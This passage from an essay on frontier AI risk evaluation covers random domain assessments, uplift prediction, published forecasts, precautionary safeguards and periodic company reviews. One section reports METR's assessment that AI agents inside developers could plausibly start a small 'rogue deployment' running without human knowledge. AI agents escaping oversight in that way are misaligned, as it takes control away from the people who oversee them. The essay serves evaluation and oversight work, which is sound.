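Bova and colleagues advise dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more dangerous abilities. If testers cover only dangers slightly beyond today's systems, each round of tests starts from the last underestimate, and the errors build up. If they test only at a distant threshold, they see models fail repeatedly, with no trend, and may cut their testing just before they need it. Bova and colleagues also find that a developer that delays building good tests has to spend more, in less time, for even a moderate chance of detecting danger.

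The paper acknowledges that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and that the sensitivity of real evaluations is hard to work out from published results. For example, the single scale fits hacking badly because finding flaws and exploiting them improved at different rates. The figures are therefore only illustrations, but the case for a mixture of tests doesn't depend on them.

### Random full assessments

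A developer could also fully assess a random sample of the domains it skips. Suppose it skips six domains, and its models have crossed the threshold in one of them unnoticed. If it draws two domains at each release, it has a one in three chance of including that domain. If a full assessment always detects a crossing, the chance of having found it after n releases is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, which is 70% after three releases and 87% after five. If an assessment detects a crossing only 80% of the time, the chance after three releases falls to 61%.

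Testing the six domains in a fixed order would be quicker on average and would cover all of them within three releases. But staff who know the order can prepare for the next two domains and neglect the rest, or release a risky model when its worst domain isn't due for testing. Drawing domains at random, without repeats until all six have been tested, still guarantees full coverage and is mostly unpredictable, though everyone can predict the last two. An outside body should make the draw so that the developer can't repeat it until it gets a result it likes.

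Full assessments of randomly chosen domains that would otherwise be skipped would also show how often developers wrongly judge a domain safe, a rate nobody has published. Developers tend to choose full assessments for domains that already look worrying, so those results don't reveal this rate. If a developer ran 20 random assessments over ten releases and found no errors, it could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 14%, assuming the cases were independent.

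This remedy is the most expensive for a single developer, and it is so slow that the developer would often have to finish the work after release. The developer would then discover some threshold crossings too late to delay the model, but still in time to strengthen safeguards or withdraw access.

### Predicting uplift from old trials

The method in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* for forecasting uplift from benchmark scores could save some of that time. It uses an equation of this form:

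U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is the weight that best fits the old trials. The benchmarks for biology might include exams and a measure of how well models follow instructions, and those for hacking might include coding and exploit-writing tests. The developer would run human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift is above a preset level.

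There is still too little data to fit a reliable equation that uses several benchmarks. The paper's list of public trials contains only nine uplift ratios, all for biological weapons and spread over four tasks. It contains none for hacking.

The proposal could also carry forward an outdated prior, because the weights would reflect what benchmark scores meant for older models with older tools. The paper lists scaffolds, larger inference budgets, extra training and users' experience among the factors most likely to increase uplift, but its equation doesn't include them.

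Benchmarks that have become too easy for models would make this worse. Suppose the old trials gave U = 2.5 × score, on a benchmark that runs from 0 to 1, and a developer runs new trials to check that prediction only when the predicted U is above 2.8. The prediction could never exceed 2.5, so the developer would never run new trials, however much its models improved.

Researchers could reduce these problems by choosing spot checks at random and adding terms for tools and inference budgets. To add those terms, they would first need trials that deliberately vary tools and budgets, which the paper recommends. The paper also recommends that when a trial finds no significant difference, researchers claim safety only if they can show that the effect lies within limits they set beforehand (equivalence testing). RAND's early exercise was probably too small to meet that standard.

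### Forecasts published before testing

A developer that plans to skip a domain could publish the probability that its new model has crossed the threshold and the range in which it expects the model's score on the hard test to fall. Once results are available, anyone can score the forecast. A common method is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a crossing as 1 and no crossing as 0. Lower scores are better.

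If the true chance of a crossing is 30%, a developer that honestly forecasts 30% will average a score of 0.21 over many forecasts, which is better than the 0.27 it would average by forecasting a reassuring 5%. But in any single case, the reassuring forecast has a 70% chance of scoring better, so an overconfident developer could score better over a short record.

Cotra published her January forecast of time horizons as a precise range, so by early March she could explain exactly why it looked too low. She then guessed that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be more than 100 hours. Results reported in November put leading models at about a work week, so her second guess may turn out too high, though METR's tasks have changed.

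Bova and colleagues recommend a similar approach to new tests. Testers would record in advance which results they expect if their current estimate of danger is right, and which if it is too low. Without that record, they could explain away almost any score. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests that national AI institutes could hold plans for uplift studies in a restricted register, so that reviewers can check them without spreading dangerous details.

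Forecasts take very little effort, but nobody can score one for a domain that never gets a full assessment. They work best alongside random assessments, which would eventually produce outcomes to score them against. Developers would also have to make much clearer claims than they do now. Cotra points out that companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that outsiders can verify or prove false.

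### Treating an uncertain threshold as crossed

If a developer still can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it can apply the stronger safeguards anyway, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did for GPT-5.3-Codex. Let p be the chance that the model has crossed, H the harm from wrongly treating it as safe, and C the cost of restricting it needlessly. The precaution is worthwhile when:

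p > C ÷ (C + H)

If missing a crossing would be 50 times as bad as a needless restriction, the developer should restrict the model once the chance of a crossing exceeds about 2%. Estimating how bad each error would be is difficult. Needless restrictions block legitimate work, including work by biologists and security researchers trying to prevent the same harms. They also cost the developer money and may push customers towards a less careful company.

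Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how much this rule could change a decision. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

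METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. However, METR thinks those models may have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement could be accurate as a best guess, but a rule that treats a threshold as crossed when this is uncertain would have required the company to act.

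A rule that restricts a model unless its developer has good evidence that it isn't dangerous gives developers a reason to build better tests. It also gives them a reason to raise the threshold for restrictions. If developers can't rule out danger in any new model, they will all get the same label, which will no longer help people tell which models are most dangerous.

Safeguards need testing too, since assuming they still work because they worked last year is the same kind of mistake as trusting an old test score. According to rud.is, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice, and retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

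### Assessing companies between releases

The remedies so far mostly apply when a developer releases a model, but its staff may use the model for weeks or months before then. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A rule tied to public release would not have covered that period.

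METR has tried assessing companies on a schedule instead. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on which confidential information it could disclose, and then published a joint report.

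METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It looked at whether agents had the ability, whether they might try, and whether safeguards would stop them. The evidence included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months, so it did not mean the second conclusion to be relied on for long.

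METR considers periodic assessments much more promising for misalignment risks than tests of one model at its release. They can cover unreleased models and the safeguards around them, and they don't depend on a developer noticing a jump in capabilities. But if assessments took place every six months, the crossing of a capability threshold would still go unexamined for three months on average, plus the time the assessment takes. METR has also continued to test individual models before release.

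The pilot gave companies a lot of control. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and all could redact confidential information. METR had the final say over the joint report, but admits it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. METR takes no payment for this work, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still needs the companies to give it access.

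METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October. The main assessment METR published from that period was its study of the pace of research at Anthropic, not a repeat of the four-company review. The study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff about eleven weeks, including around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

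That is about 27 weeks of one person's work. Covering four companies twice a year at the same depth would take four or five people full-time, for one risk domain. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so access is probably a bigger obstacle than money. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models.

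Independent evaluators' access has begun to improve. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which could extend this kind of assessment to biology.

### Too little time, outgrown tests and competing priorities

Outside testers can build hard tests, retest older models and inspect company records at any time, so these remedies don't have to add to the work before a release. This matters because testers have been getting less time before releases, and developers may object that no more work will fit. Continuous access would also let testers learn how to use a company's systems before they have three days to judge a new model.

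Competition could still reduce the effort developers put into new tests. In one of Bova and colleagues' simulations, generous early funding keeps estimates accurate for a while, but then AI systems become more capable than the tests can detect, and the error grows quickly. The dangers would therefore seem well understood just before the tests stopped working. Bova and colleagues suggest that, if new systems are arriving too fast to test, governments could consider requiring developers to raise capability in smaller steps.

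Even hard tests soon become too easy. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's suite that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Tests like this leave room to measure improvement, but people have to grade them.

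Making tasks longer may not be enough to make a test harder. Cotra argues that a month-long software project is often a collection of shorter tasks, which a group of AI agents could divide among themselves. A model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might then make progress on projects of almost any size.

Replacing an outgrown test also lets a developer choose an easier standard. METR (2024) warned that companies under pressure could design new tests to produce the result they want, and called for independent experts to examine them. A developer can help by introducing the replacement before models outgrow the old test, then running both on the same model so that outsiders can compare the scores.

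The last objection is that these remedies take testers away from domains where models are already close to a threshold. Suppose a company has 100 days of testers' time per release. Hard tests in six skipped domains might take six days, and two random full assessments might take 30, which leaves 64 for everything else. Drawing only one domain would save 15 days but cut the chance of finding the domain where the model has crossed a threshold within three releases from 70% to 42%. That may be reasonable when another domain needs urgent attention. Dropping the hard tests would save only six days and leave most of the skipped domains unchecked.

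A company that treats an uncertain threshold as crossed and applies the stronger safeguards can save some time, because it no longer has to prove that each new model is below that threshold. But it still has to test whether the safeguards work and whether the model has reached the next level. OpenAI judged a model Critical in hacking about seven months after it first treated one as High.
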